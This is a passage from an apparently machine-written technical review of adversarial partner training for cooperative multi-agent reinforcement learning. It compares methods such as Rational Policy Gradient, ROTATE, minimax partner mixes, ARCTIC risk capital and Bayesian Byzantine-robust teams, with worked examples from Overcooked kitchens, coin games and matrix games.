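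To prevent this, Lauffer and colleagues have the adversary spend a small share of its training with the ego agent and reward it for doing well there. They call this partner-play regularisation. They gave this part of training a weight of 0.1 in the kitchens and 0.15 in the coin game described below. If the weight is too high, the manipulator loses its influence and the adversary learns to cooperate with the ego agent.

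### The cook who walks the other way

In Cramped Room, the constrained adversary reduced a self-play agent's score from 240 to 4.6, or from twelve soups per episode to about one every four episodes, without blocking the plates. The self-play agent had learned to move clockwise around its partner, so the adversary moved counterclockwise, and the two waited for each other to get out of the way.

This attack exposes a weakness that ordinary cross-play can miss and that the ego agent could fix by learning to step aside. In the tests by Gessler and colleagues, agents trained separately did almost as well together in this kitchen as agents trained together. The separately trained agents may all have learned compatible ways to move around each other, whereas the adversary's training searched for a partner that moved differently.

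The search is unreliable, though. In an earlier version of the paper, it found a weakness in only two of five runs, with scores of 4.6 and 15.1. At that rate, a developer who ran it once would have a 60% chance of concluding that the agent was safe from sensible partners.

Lauffer and colleagues also applied the constraint to diversity training in the same kitchen. Without it, agents scored 240 with their own partners and 1.25 when partners were mixed. CoMeDi agents scored 220 and 2, respectively. In both cases, the mixed scores were low because agents blocked the plate dispenser. With the constraint, agents scored 240 both with their own partners and when partners were mixed.

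In other kitchens, this constrained diversity training produced agents that cooperated with a wider range of partners than self-play agents. In Forced Coordination, for example, the agent receiving the onions could adapt to different ways of passing them, while self-play agents mostly handled only one. The test partners all came from self-play or diversity training, so the test didn't measure how the agents would handle a deliberately hostile partner.

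### Coins of two colours

In the coin game, two agents move around a grid and collect red and green coins. When they meet and interact, the game draws one coin at random from each agent's collection. Both agents get a reward of 1 if the colours match and 0 otherwise. For the test below, Lauffer and colleagues hid each agent's position from the other, so neither could react to the other's movements.

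The table gives the ego agent's average reward. A regret attack looks for a partner with which another agent could do much better than the ego agent does.

| How the ego agent trained | At the end of training | Unrestricted adversary | Constrained minimiser | Constrained regret attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Against an unrestricted minimiser | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
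| Against a constrained minimiser | 0.65 | 0.0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Against an unrestricted regret adversary | 0.13 | 0.0 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Against a constrained regret adversary | 0.93 | 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Constrained diversity training | 0.98 | 0.0 | 0.96 | 0.25 |

The second row confirms the argument from the matrix game. The unrestricted minimiser learned to collect no coins, so the ego agent got no reward during training and earned nothing in any of the tests. With the constraint, training ended at a reward of 0.65, and the ego agent scored 0.88 and 0.72 under the two constrained attacks.

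Those two scores are probably too favourable. Both are higher than the 0.65 the ego agent earned with its training adversary, so neither test seems to have produced a partner as harmful as that adversary. The first row is clearer evidence that the constrained minimiser is a weak test. The self-play agent scored 0.96 against the minimiser and 0.16 against the regret attack. Both attackers had to satisfy the same constraint, so a perfect constrained minimiser would have reduced the score to 0.16 or less.

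Diversity training made agents more adaptable in the kitchens, but under the regret attack it did only slightly better than self-play (last row). The agents couldn't observe their partner's position in this test, which probably removed much of the benefit of learning to adapt.

### Cost and convergence

Following gradients through another agent's learning takes extra computation, and estimates based on sampled play are noisy. Lauffer and colleagues needed large batches to keep learning stable. They also used a simpler algorithm than PPO, because PPO's limits on updates might interfere with the gradients. In their experiments, constrained diversity training took about three times as long as the unconstrained version, which took about twice as long as training without diversity.

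The method also comes with no proof that the adversary ends up with a rational policy. The adversary keeps learning to do well with its manipulator, but training may stop before it reaches a best response. The method therefore satisfies the rationality constraint only approximately.

### Partners that the constraint excludes

Real partners may be broken, careless or hostile, and the rationality constraint excludes many of them. The clearest case is an attacker who takes control of one of the cooks and may be willing to keep blocking the plates.

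In the coin game, leaving such partners out of training does little harm. Neither agent can earn anything alone, so no policy would protect the ego agent from a partner that refuses to take part. In other games, leaving out harmful partners can make the ego agent vulnerable. In Attack-Defense, the partner's harmful action, Z, always earns the partner 0, while Y always earns it 2. Z is therefore never a best response, and the constraint rules it out. If the ego agent plays X, it earns 3 whether the partner plays X or Y, the two remaining actions. A constrained adversary could not lower that reward, so the ego agent would never learn to protect itself from a real attacker by playing Y.

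The constraint therefore doesn't separate useful attacks from useless ones, because it is based on whether an attack makes sense for the partner, while an attack's training value depends on whether the ego agent has a better reply. An irrational attack can still teach the ego agent something, as hostile partners did in Asymmetric Advantages.

Partners that are only slightly imperfect can fail the test too. In another game from Lauffer and colleagues, the partner's action E earns both players 1 whatever the ego agent does. C earns them 0.9 if the ego agent plays A and 0 if it plays B, while D does the reverse. A partner that habitually plays C could achieve 90% of the maximum with a teammate that plays A. But E is always better than C, so a constrained adversary never plays C. An ego agent that plays B therefore never learns that this partner would leave it with 0. An unrestricted adversary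 would teach it about both C and D.

The constraint allows partners that are wrong about whom they are playing with. *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (2026) uses a model of limited reasoning in which a level-0 player follows some fixed behaviour and a player at each higher level best responds to an opponent one level below. Every player above level 0 satisfies the constraint, even if it has badly misjudged the ego agent. A level-0 player may violate it, and so may a person who chooses the right plan but sometimes drops an onion.

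Designers who have data on real partners can limit the adversary by what those partners tend to do instead. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) trains simulated traffic to lower the ego car's return while staying close to a reference model of traffic behaviour. The ideal adversary multiplies the reference probability of each behaviour by an amount that grows exponentially with the harm it causes:

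**adversary's probability ∝ reference probability × exp(harm ÷ τ)**

A larger τ keeps the adversary closer to the reference. Suppose other cars brake suddenly 1% of the time and drive normally otherwise, and the ego car loses 10 points when they brake suddenly. With τ = 2, the adversary brakes suddenly about 60% of the time. This approach includes clumsy behaviour that the rationality constraint would reject, but it gives zero probability to anything the reference model never does, so it is no better at preparing an agent for a new kind of attack.

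### Sabotage that the constraint allows

The constraint can also be too permissive. Wang and colleagues point out that a policy may be a best response from the start of an episode and still sabotage the task in situations that its ideal partner never reaches. They describe a robot chef that cooks competently in a narrow kitchen but stops for the rest of the episode if anyone comes too close. Its ideal partner keeps its distance, so the robot never stops. If the robot otherwise cooks as well as possible, it satisfies the constraint.

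In principle, an ego agent could learn to stay away from this robot. But an inexperienced agent that moves at random will often come too close, and nothing it does afterwards can earn a reward. Wang and colleagues therefore require a partner to remain competent in the situations that the ego agent encounters.

Ties create a wider gap in the constraint. If π′ keeps the reward at zero whatever anyone else does, every policy earns the same and is therefore a best response to π′. Refusing to collect coins is then a best response to a partner that also refuses, so the constraint as written allows the attack it should exclude. The matrix game avoids this problem only because E is strictly worse than C against every partner.

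Rational Policy Gradient gives some protection against this because it doesn't encourage sabotage by an adversary that earns nothing with its manipulator, and partner-play regularisation encourages the adversary to cooperate with the ego agent. But the earlier version of the paper reports that poor training settings could make the manipulator's policy collapse, leaving it with very little reward. The adversary might then do badly with the ego agent because it had never learned to play well with anyone. A tester can check for this by measuring how much the adversary earns with its manipulator. If a counterclockwise cook earns close to 240 with a counterclockwise partner and 4.6 with the ego agent, the attack has exposed a failure to coordinate, but if it earns almost nothing with either, the result shows little about the ego agent.

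## Can an adversary be made to look for weaknesses the agent can fix?

An adversary can be trained to maximise the agent's shortfall instead of minimising its return. The shortfall is the gap between what the agent earns with the adversary and what a better-matched partner could earn. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent earns only 4.6 with a cook who walks counterclockwise, but a partner who moves the same way could earn about 240, so the shortfall is about 235. The agent also earns almost nothing with a cook who blocks the plates, but no other partner could do better, so an adversary trained on the shortfall gains nothing by blocking them.

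Wang and colleagues call the shortfall cooperative regret. For an ego agent πᵢ, a partner πⱼ and a state s, it is

**CR(πᵢ, πⱼ, s) = V(s | πⱼ, BR(πⱼ)) − V(s | πⱼ, πᵢ)**

The first term is the expected return from s onward when the partner plays with its best response, BR(πⱼ), so it is the most any agent could get with this partner. The second term is the ego agent's expected return with the same partner. Regret can't be negative, and it is zero if the ego agent matches the best response's return.

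With a fixed set of partners, lowering the average regret is the same as raising the average return, because the first term of the regret doesn't depend on the ego agent. The two goals differ when an adversary chooses the partners.

### The lowest return and the highest regret

Suppose the ego agent always plays A in the one-step game where the partner can force a return of −1 by playing E.

| Partner plays | Best possible return | Ego agent's return | Regret |
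|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| E | −1 | −1 | 0 |

An adversary that minimises the return plays E. One that maximises regret plays D, and the ego agent can respond by playing B more often. An even mixture of A and B minimises the largest regret, and the rationality constraint led to the same mixture.

The two approaches differ in the Attack-Defense game. The rationality constraint rules out the partner's attack, Z, but a regret adversary will use it against an ego agent that plays X, because X earns 0 against Z when Y would have earned 2, a regret of 2. The ego agent then learns to play Y some of the time. It doesn't learn to play Y always, because with a friendly partner Y earns 2 when X would have earned 3, a regret of 1. Its largest regret is lowest, at two thirds, when it plays X a third of the time. Under attack, this mixture earns an average of only 1.33, while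 always playing Y guarantees 2, so minimising regret gives up some protection to earn more with friendly partners.

Measuring regret also can't replace measuring harm. When a hijacked partner blocks the plates, the self-play cook loses all of its 240 points, but its regret is zero because no cook could have done better.

The idea of training on regret comes from PAIRED, a 2020 method by Michael Dennis and colleagues for choosing training environments rather than partners. An adversary proposes environments, and each is attempted by the agent being trained, called the protagonist, and by an antagonist allied with the adversary. The adversary's reward is the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's. An environment that neither agent can solve gives it no reward, so it learns to propose ones that are hard but solvable. If the adversary is a partner instead, it can behave differently with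 each agent. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* points out that it can then cooperate with the antagonist and sabotage the protagonist. The paper addresses this by giving the adversary a manipulator, which produces the constrained regret adversary of the coin game.

### A new partner in every round

ROTATE, the method of Wang and colleagues, deals with the problem by changing what the adversary's reward measures. Each round of training has four steps:

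1. Freeze the ego agent, and create a new partner and a best-response agent, both untrained.
2. Train the partner to do well with the best-response agent and badly with the ego agent. Meanwhile, train the best-response agent to do as well as possible with the partner.
3. Add the finished partner to a buffer that holds all earlier ones.
4. Train the ego agent with partners drawn from the buffer, each with equal probability.

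The experiments ran for 20 or 30 rounds. The partners respond only to the current state, but the ego agent remembers what has happened in the episode, so it can work out what kind of partner it has and adapt.

The buffer keeps the cook who could use either of two shared pots from switching endlessly. When Wang and colleagues removed the buffer and trained the ego agent only with the newest partner, scores fell on five of six tasks.

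The method does not favour the partners with the highest regret when drawing from the buffer, because some regret is unavoidable. Suppose the ego agent and its partner must each pick up one of two objects at the same moment, and succeed only if they choose different ones. If one possible partner always takes the first object and another always takes the second, no ego agent can have zero regret with both. Concentrating on whichever partner currently has the higher regret could make the agent switch back and forth between the objects without improving.

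### Keeping the partner competent

Maximising regret does not always avoid useless partners. Wang and colleagues give a one-step game in which the highest-regret partner is also the lowest-return one:

| | Partner plays X | Partner plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Ego agent plays A** | 5 | 1 |
| **Ego agent plays B** | 5 | 0 |

If the ego agent plays A with probability p, its regret is 0 against X and 1 − p against Y. The adversary therefore chooses Y, even though the team can earn at most 1 with Y and earns 5 with X whatever the ego agent does.

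To discourage this, the adversary's objective can include a competence term, λ times the partner's return when paired with its best response. X is then worth 5λ and Y is worth 1 − p + λ, so any λ above 0.25 makes the adversary choose X. But the ego agent learns nothing from X, whereas it would have learned to prefer A by training with Y. A competent partner is therefore not always useful for training, and too much weight on competence can remove a partner the agent would have learned from.

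The first of two theorems puts a minimum on competence. If a partner maximises regret plus the weighted term, measured from the start of the episode, then

**best-response return ≥ λ/(λ + 1) × R_max + 1/(λ + 1) × R_min**

R_max is the highest return that any partner could achieve with its own best response, and R_min is the lowest return that any partner could force on the ego agent. If these are 200 and 0, then with λ = 4 the partner must be able to earn at least 160 with some agent. To guarantee 190, λ would have to be 19.

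### The robot that stops

This guarantee covers only what the partner can achieve from the start of the episode. The robot chef that shuts down when anyone comes too close can satisfy it, because its ideal partner never triggers the shutdown.

An example with invented numbers shows why an adversary would favor such a robot. Suppose the ego agent always comes too close. While the robot is working, its ideal partner can earn 100 and the ego agent earns 60. Once the robot stops, neither earns anything. For simplicity, the example ignores elapsed time, so later states are worth as much as the start.

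| Objective | Robot keeps cooking | Robot stops |
|---|---|---|
| Scored from the start only | 40 + 100λ | 100 + 100λ |
| States reached with the ego agent | 40 + 100λ₁ | 0 |
| States reached with the ideal partner | 40 + 100λ₂ | 100 + 100λ₂ |

The first row is the objective from the theorem. Stopping raises it by 60 because the shutdown hurts the ego agent without affecting the ideal partner. This increase is the same for every value of λ, so a heavier competence weight can't remove the incentive to stop.

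ROTATE adds the scores in the second and third rows instead. In the states reached with the ego agent, the robot has already stopped, so even the best partner earns nothing from there, and both regret and the competence term are zero. Cooking scores higher than stopping if 80 + 100λ₁ exceeds 100, or when λ₁ is above 0.2. With no weight on competence, the robot would still score higher by stopping, so measuring regret in later states removes the incentive to stop only when combined with the competence term.

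To calculate these scores, the training program saves states from play with the ego agent and continues from them with the best-response agent, and vice versa. If the environment can't return to a saved state, the program can swap the partner's teammate partway through an episode. The swaps also make it harder for a partner to tell from the situation which teammate it has, since either may appear in any of these states.

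The second theorem covers states from both kinds of play. With Λ = λ₁ + λ₂, it guarantees that

**average best-response return ≥ Λ/(Λ + 2) × R_max + 2/(Λ + 2) × R_min**

where all three returns are now averages over the states that partners visit. With both weights at 4, as in two of the experiments, the minimum is 80% of R_max plus 20% of R_min.

Because the minimum applies to an average, a partner could be useless in a fifth of states and still meet it if R_min is zero and all states are equally valuable. Both theorems also assume that training finds the partner with the highest possible score, which it may not do in practice. Two of the 30 partners from one foraging run had learned to do nothing, and the team scored zero with them whoever else was playing. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the theorems don't prove that competent partners make the ego agent learn better, so that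 has to be tested in experiments.

### Does it work?

The clearest test of the later-state scoring is a game Wang and colleagues designed to tempt partners into sabotage. Two agents play for up to five steps. At each step they can cooperate by playing H or T, or they can play S, which gives the team −1 and ends the game. Because the agents see all previous moves, there are 341 situations in which a partner has to act.

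When the adversary maximised regret from the start only, its last partner played S with near certainty in over a third of these situations, while ROTATE's last partner almost never played it. Adding a competence term to the start-only objective reduced sabotage, but its average probability was still 0.21 with λ = 5. ROTATE reached zero with λ₁ = 3 and λ₂ = 0. With λ₁ = 0 and λ₂ = 5, the probability was 0.08, so competence in the states reached with the ego agent mattered more, as in the robot example.

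The main experiment covered the foraging game and the five original kitchens, with the 9 to 13 unfamiliar partners per task described earlier. Some partners came from independent training runs, some came from BRDiv (a method for generating incompatible teams), and some were hand-written programs. The first two result columns show the average return, or the percentage of food collected. The last two show each method's return with its worst test partner, as a percentage of the best return Wang and colleagues found for that partner.

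| Task | ROTATE | Best baseline | ROTATE, worst partner | Best baseline, worst partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 89.5 | 85.8 (CoMeDi) | 79% | 78% (CoMeDi) |
| Cramped Room | 175.1 | 145.2 (CoMeDi) | 34% | 28% (Minimax Return) |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 251.7 | 258.6 (Minimax Return) | 56% | 64% (Minimax Return) |
| Counter Circuit | 83.2 | 75.3 (PAIRED) | 39% | 38% (PAIRED) |
| Coordination Ring | 115.5 | 111.6 (CoMeDi) | 42% | 33% (PAIRED) |
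| Forced Coordination | 107.0 | 103.5 (CoMeDi) | 47% | 43% (BRDiv) |

ROTATE had the best average on five of six tasks, and no single baseline came close to it on every task. Its lead was large in Cramped Room and small in Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination, where a randomly chosen ROTATE run was not reliably better than a CoMeDi run with the same partner.

The last two columns are less impressive. With their worst partner in Cramped Room, ROTATE's agents earned only about a third of what was possible, and the margins over the best baseline in Foraging and Counter Circuit are within measurement error. The worst partner in each case also came from a set of a dozen or so competent ones, so these results give little evidence of how the agents would do with a hostile partner.

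Scoring later states made less difference in these tasks than in the sabotage game. ROTATE beat the version that maximised regret only from the start, without a competence term, on every task except Asymmetric Advantages. But adding the competence term to that version reduced ROTATE's lead on four of the six tasks. Partners in the kitchens may have had fewer chances to set the kind of trap the sabotage game was built around.

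Higher competence weights made the training partners easier to work with, so the ego agent's returns during training rose. But in Counter Circuit, Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, agents did best with unfamiliar partners when the weights were intermediate. Higher weights worked better on the other three tasks. The most cooperative partners were therefore not always the best to train with, which fits the small game in which the agent could learn nothing from the competent partner. A designer has to tune the weights for each task, and Wang and colleagues used values from 2 to 10 for λ₁ and from 0 to 10 for λ₂.

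The partners looked mostly sensible. In Counter Circuit, Wang and colleagues identified six ways of working, including cooks who pass onions across the counter, a cook who receives onions and serves the soup, and cooks who do nearly everything alone. None blocked the way or hoarded ingredients. They also replaced some or all of the best-response agent's actions with random ones. The average return fell gradually, from 141 with no random actions to 102 when half were random and 16 when all were. It would have dropped suddenly if the partners had punished any departure from their expected routine.

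The weakest part of the method is probably its estimate of regret, which depends on how well the best-response agent has learned. In Counter Circuit, estimated regret peaked at between 25 and 50 points per round. Wang and colleagues trained new best-response agents for five of the partners, with twice the training. The new agents scored 23 points higher than the original with one partner and 29 points lower with another. The average difference was below 1 point, so the errors showed no consistent direction, but the error for a single partner can be as large as the regret itself. In Asymmetric Advantages, estimated regret was negative after the eighth round. True regret can't be negative, so the best-response agents must have done worse than the ego agent they were meant to outperform.

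ROTATE also worked with limited visibility and with more than two players. In a foraging game where agents could see only two squares around them, ROTATE scored 89% of the normalised maximum with a network that guessed the hidden parts of the grid and 75% without it, while CoMeDi scored 70%. In a game with two ego agents and two partners, ROTATE scored 89% and CoMeDi 67%.

When paired with partners that imitate recorded human players, ROTATE earned between 61% and 87% of what two imitators earn together, depending on the kitchen. It had the highest average in only two of the five kitchens, but other strong methods failed badly in at least one. CoMeDi, for instance, was slightly ahead of ROTATE in Cramped Room and Counter Circuit but earned only 43% in Asymmetric Advantages.

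### A worst-case mix of known partners

An adversary can't invent sabotage if it can only choose among existing partners. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) first trains a fixed set of partners with different preferences, then lets the adversary control only how often each one appears. As the ego agent trains, the adversary shifts probability toward the partners that give it the lowest return or, in a second version, the highest regret. The ego agent may also have to play with copies of itself.

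If both sides reach their optimum in the lowest-return version, the ego agent has the best worst-case return that any policy can achieve on this set, and any other mix of the same partners gives it at least as much. The guarantee extends to partners outside the set, but it weakens quickly. If every new partner's action probabilities are within a distance ε of those of some training partner, the worst-case return can fall by at most

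**ε × T² × R / 2**

where T is the number of steps and R is the largest reward in one step. The square of T makes this limit very loose for long tasks, because a small difference in behaviour can lead to a different situation at every later step.

The bound is loose even in a short game. Villin and colleagues trained agents on three rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which mutual cooperation gives each player 4 per round, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. The training set had nine simple strategies, and the test partners differed from them by up to ε = 0.5. The bound allows the worst-case return to fall by 11.25, although the lowest-return version was guaranteed only 3 to begin with. In the experiment, the worst-case return didn't fall.

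That agent got its 3 points by defecting against a partner that always defects, which is the best possible score against that partner. But the adversary had concentrated so heavily on the defector that the agent never learned how to respond to cooperation. Its largest regret was 9, which is what two copies of an agent lose by defecting for three rounds instead of cooperating. The highest-regret version had a worst-case return of 2.26 and a largest regret of 3.79. As in Attack-Defense, training on regret left the agent somewhat less protected against a hostile partner but improved its results with friendly ones.

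In a cooking game where each player sees only part of the kitchen, the lowest-return version performed best. The table shows results with ten new partners from a separate training run, averaged over two kitchens and three training runs.

| Partners in training | Average return | Lowest return with any partner | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-return mix | 195.7 | 66.0 | 266.4 |
| Highest-regret mix | 172.2 | 65.1 | 248.2 |
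| Equal mix | 151.4 | 33.6 | 327.1 |
| Copies of itself | 117.4 | 6.7 | 367.5 |

Both adversarial mixes roughly doubled the lowest return compared with an equal mix, and also raised the average. Villin and colleagues suggest that changing the mix of partners during training works as a kind of curriculum. They also suggest that the regret version did worse on average because it estimated the best responses inaccurately, a weakness that also affects ROTATE.

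Minimising the return worked here because they built the set from partners the ego agent could learn from. They assume that, for every partner, at least two policies would earn different returns, so the ego agent's behaviour always matters. Their training program also picked a partner at random 5% of the time, which kept the adversary from dropping any of them entirely.

The worst-case mix did clearly better than the equal one in these results, which gives some reason to question ROTATE's equal draws from its buffer of old partners. However, ROTATE's adversary already creates each new partner to exploit the current agent, and Wang and colleagues worry that also favouring the hardest old partners would cause training to cycle. They leave the combination to future work.

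Unsupervised partner design, which Ruhdorfer and colleagues proposed in 2025, creates partners by mixing the ego agent's own policy with biased random behaviour, so it needs neither a stock of partners nor a trained adversary. It scores partners by how much the agent's results with them vary, and favours those with high scores. A partner with whom the agent always fails or always succeeds gets a low score. Calculating the score doesn't require a best response, but luck alone can also make results vary.

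### Searching among plausible partners

In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025), Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues let the adversary create new partners, but only through a model of cooperative play. They recorded 100,000 episodes between agents from a varied population, then trained a variational autoencoder on them. This network compresses each episode into a short list of numbers and learns to reproduce the player's actions from that list. Different lists produce different styles of play, including blends of the recorded styles.

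After that, the model stays frozen, so the adversary can't teach it a new way to sabotage the task. The adversary chooses only the list of numbers, and its reward is the ego agent's regret with the resulting partner. Early in training, the adversary tried partners from all over the model's range. Later it concentrated on one region at a time, presumably moving on once the ego agent had learned to handle the partners there.

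Freezing the model was not enough without also rewarding the adversary for regret. When Chaudhary and colleagues rewarded it for low returns instead, it mostly stayed in one region, where it found partners such as a cook who stands still in a corner. The ego agents trained with this adversary did worse. A model trained on cooperative play can still produce useless partners, and an adversary rewarded for low returns will find them.

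Their estimate of regret can be too low, though, because it uses the partner's return with a copy of itself in place of its return with a best response. A cook who only fetches onions might work very well with a cook who serves the soup, but it would earn nothing with a copy of itself, because neither would serve. The estimated regret for this cook would be zero, so the adversary would have no reason to choose it, however badly the ego agent played with it.

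Chaudhary and colleagues tested their agents with 40 people recruited online. Each person played six rounds, each with an agent trained by a different method, in random order. One of the other five methods, GAMMA, uses the same kind of generative model as theirs but picks partners from it at random, so comparing GAMMA with their method shows how much the adversary adds.

In Counter Circuit, the two methods did not differ significantly, possibly because both were already close to the best achievable score. In a harder kitchen, where players had to settle on either onions or tomatoes for the soup, the adversarially trained agents scored 38% higher than the previous best method. The adversary seems to help most where partners can differ in more ways. The players were all trying to make soup, so the study measured how well the agents adapt to people, not how well they withstand someone who wants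 them to fail.

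## What does the protection cost, and can it be had without a trained adversary?

The cooks trained with PRIM gave up about a tenth of their reward to limit the harm their partners could do. In *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation*, Roman, Dennis and colleagues (2021) argue that some trade-off between protection and reward is unavoidable, because an agent can't gain from cooperation without giving its partner a chance to exploit it. They also show that the trade-off can be very small if the two interact for long enough.

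### Risking only what cooperation has earned

Their main example is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both players either cooperate or defect, and the agent's payoffs are:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 0.75 | 0 |
| **Agent defects** | 1 | 0.25 |

An agent that always defects gets at least 0.25 per round whatever its partner does, and no policy can guarantee more. A policy is ε-safe if its expected total can't fall more than ε below this guarantee. Against a defector, cooperating with probability α lowers an agent's expected payoff by α/4, so an agent with ε = 0 can never cooperate in the first round. If its partner cooperates only in return for cooperation, both will defect forever and earn 0.25 per round instead of 0.75.

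A tiny ε is enough to escape. The agent starts with ε as its risk capital, the amount of reward it is prepared to lose, and never risks more than its current capital in any round. It adds whatever it earns above 0.25 to the capital and subtracts any shortfall. The capital never falls below zero, so the agent's expected total reward stays within ε of the guarantee.

With these payoffs, the capital changes each round by 0.75β − 0.25α, where α and β are the probabilities that the agent and its partner cooperate. In the table, the agent starts with ε = 0.01. The partner defects in the first round and then cooperates with the probability the agent used in the previous round.

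| Round | Capital at start | Agent cooperates | Partner cooperates | Capital at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 4% | 0% | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0% | 4% | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 12% | 0% | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0% | 12% | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 36% | 0% | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0% | 36% | 0.27 |
| 7 | 0.27 | 100% | 0% | 0.02 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 8% | 100% | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 100% | 8% | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 100% | 100% | 1.06 |

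From then on, both players cooperate in every round. The capital triples every two rounds at first, so an agent that risks only a third as much needs two more rounds to reach that point. Roman and colleagues prove a more general result of this kind, in which the loss from a cautious start stops growing once the game is long enough.

The example depends on a partner that responds to the agent's probability of cooperating. A partner that observed only the agent's moves would see a defection in the first round 96% of the time, and would defect in return. The agent would then have no capital for a second attempt, because the rule subtracts the average loss from the gamble even when the agent happens to defect.

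Roman and colleagues build a learning method called ARCTIC on this idea. It plans for a mixture of a worst-case opponent, with weight 1 − ε, and a partner that rewards cooperation, with weight ε. After each round, it updates ε based on what the agent earned. The table gives average scores over 100 rounds, in which constant mutual cooperation would earn 75 and constant mutual defection 25. The "trusting agent" learned to expect partners to repay cooperation.

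| Agent | With a copy of itself | With the trusting agent | With a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | 25.0 | 70.3 | 25.0 |
| Trusting agent | 55.2 | 55.2 | 9.9 |
| ARCTIC, no starting capital | 34.1 | 57.8 | 24.8 |
| ARCTIC, starting capital of 1 | 45.4 | 56.2 | 24.6 |

With starting capital, ARCTIC scored only 0.2 points lower against a defector and 11 points higher with a copy of itself. It gave up more for protection in Stag Hunt, a game in which ordinary learners cooperate readily. Ordinary learners scored 99.5 with each other but 0.1 against an adversary, while ARCTIC with starting capital scored 73.4 and 24.6, respectively.

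The method requires knowing how much reward the agent can guarantee itself, and that guarantee may offer no protection. In the Forced Coordination kitchen, a hostile partner can prevent every soup, so the guarantee is zero and every policy counts as safe by this definition. Roman and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't protect against a greedy partner. Such a partner could take nearly all the gains from cooperation, and the agent would accept this as long as it earned slightly more than its guarantee.

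### Working out who is hostile

Risk capital is a crude record of how a partner has behaved. An agent can also estimate the probability that its partner is hostile and choose its actions accordingly. Suppose it plays the Attack-Defense game ten times with the same partner, which has a 20% chance of being hostile. Playing X earns 3 with a friendly partner and 0 under attack, while playing Y always earns 2.

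| Policy | Friendly partner | Hostile partner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always X | 30 | 0 | 24 |
| Always Y | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| X until the first attack, then Y | 30 | 18 | 27.6 |

The agent that watches its partner loses nothing when the partner is friendly, and only 2 points compared with the safest policy when it is hostile. (The 18 assumes an attack in the first round, which is when it does the most harm.)

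Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, built such inference into the training of teams. In a Byzantine failure, a component may do anything at all, and the others don't know which one has failed. Their model assigns each team member a hidden type at the start of an episode, cooperative or adversarial, with no more than one adversary. Each agent then chooses its actions to maximise

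**E over θ ~ p(θ | H) of [ min over π̂ of V(s, θ) ]**

where θ gives everyone's type, H is what the agent has seen and done so far, π̂ is the adversary's policy and V is the team's expected return. Earlier defences such as RoM-Q in effect used p(θ), the probabilities before the episode begins, so they had to find one compromise between cooperating and defending.

An agent can't calculate p(θ | H) exactly after deployment because Bayes' rule requires the other agents' policies. Li and colleagues therefore train a network to estimate this probability from the history, using the true types as labels, and feed the estimate into the agent's policy. An adversary trains at the same time as the team, but at a faster rate.

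They prove that, against a worst-case adversary, this approach eventually does at least as well as the best policy based on the initial probabilities. The proof relies on the estimates converging on the true types, which requires a hostile partner to behave differently from a friendly one. If a hostile partner behaves normally until one decisive action, the agent can't identify it before that action causes harm.

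They tested the method, EIR-MAPPO (EIR for short), in a matrix game, a foraging game and a StarCraft battle of four soldiers against three. Then they trained new adversaries to attack the finished teams by controlling each member in turn. EIR teams came close to the highest reward achievable under attack, did as well as teams told the true types, and cooperated normally as well as ordinary teams did. A version without inference made mistakes. For example, when the adversary's soldier walked forward, two wounded soldiers retreated as if help were coming, and the enemy immediately killed a weaker soldier they had left behind.

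### More than one kind of bad partner

Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, keep the inference but object to training against a single worst-case adversary. A broken robot, or a partner with its own aims, may behave nothing like an adversary that minimises the team's reward, so a defence against that adversary may work poorly against them. Training may also find an adversary that is only locally the worst. A team that has met only one kind of adversary may fail to recognise another and then earn less than its supposedly guaranteed return. Kazari and Dán add that the resulting policies typically perform worse than ordinary ones when everyone cooperates.

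Their method, BATPAL, trains against adversaries of several strengths. It first trains an ordinary team and freezes it as a reference, then rates each adversary by

**severity = (normal return − return with this adversary) ÷ (normal return − lowest return any adversary can force)**

where all the returns are those of the reference team. The scale runs from 0 to 1, and the experiments divide it into four equal bands. In each band, an adversary learns to do as much harm as possible to the team in training, while the harm it would do to the reference team stays within the band.

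For example, suppose the reference team normally earns 100 and the worst adversary would cut that to 20. Adversaries in the mildest band leave the team with 80 to 100, and those in the most severe band leave it with 20 to 40. A mild adversary therefore can't become a complete saboteur. Checking whether an adversary is still in its band takes separate episodes with the reference team, and if it has left the band, the next update only pushes it back.

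The team learns to estimate which member is compromised and how severely. For fully observable games, Kazari and Dán prove that a policy prepared for the worst adversary in a severity band also does reasonably well against the others in that band. In the example, its return is at most 20 below the best possible in the mildest band and at most 80 below in the most severe.

The table compares teams trained with BATPAL, with EIR and in the ordinary way. None of them trained against the attacker, which minimises the team's reward. The last column is for a team that did, and that was told the attacker was present. StarCraft results are win rates. For the other two tasks, Kazari and Dán rescaled the rewards to run from 0 to 1.

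| Task | No attack: ordinary | EIR | BATPAL | Under attack: ordinary | EIR | BATPAL | Known attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 0.97 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Covering landmarks | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| StarCraft, five units | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
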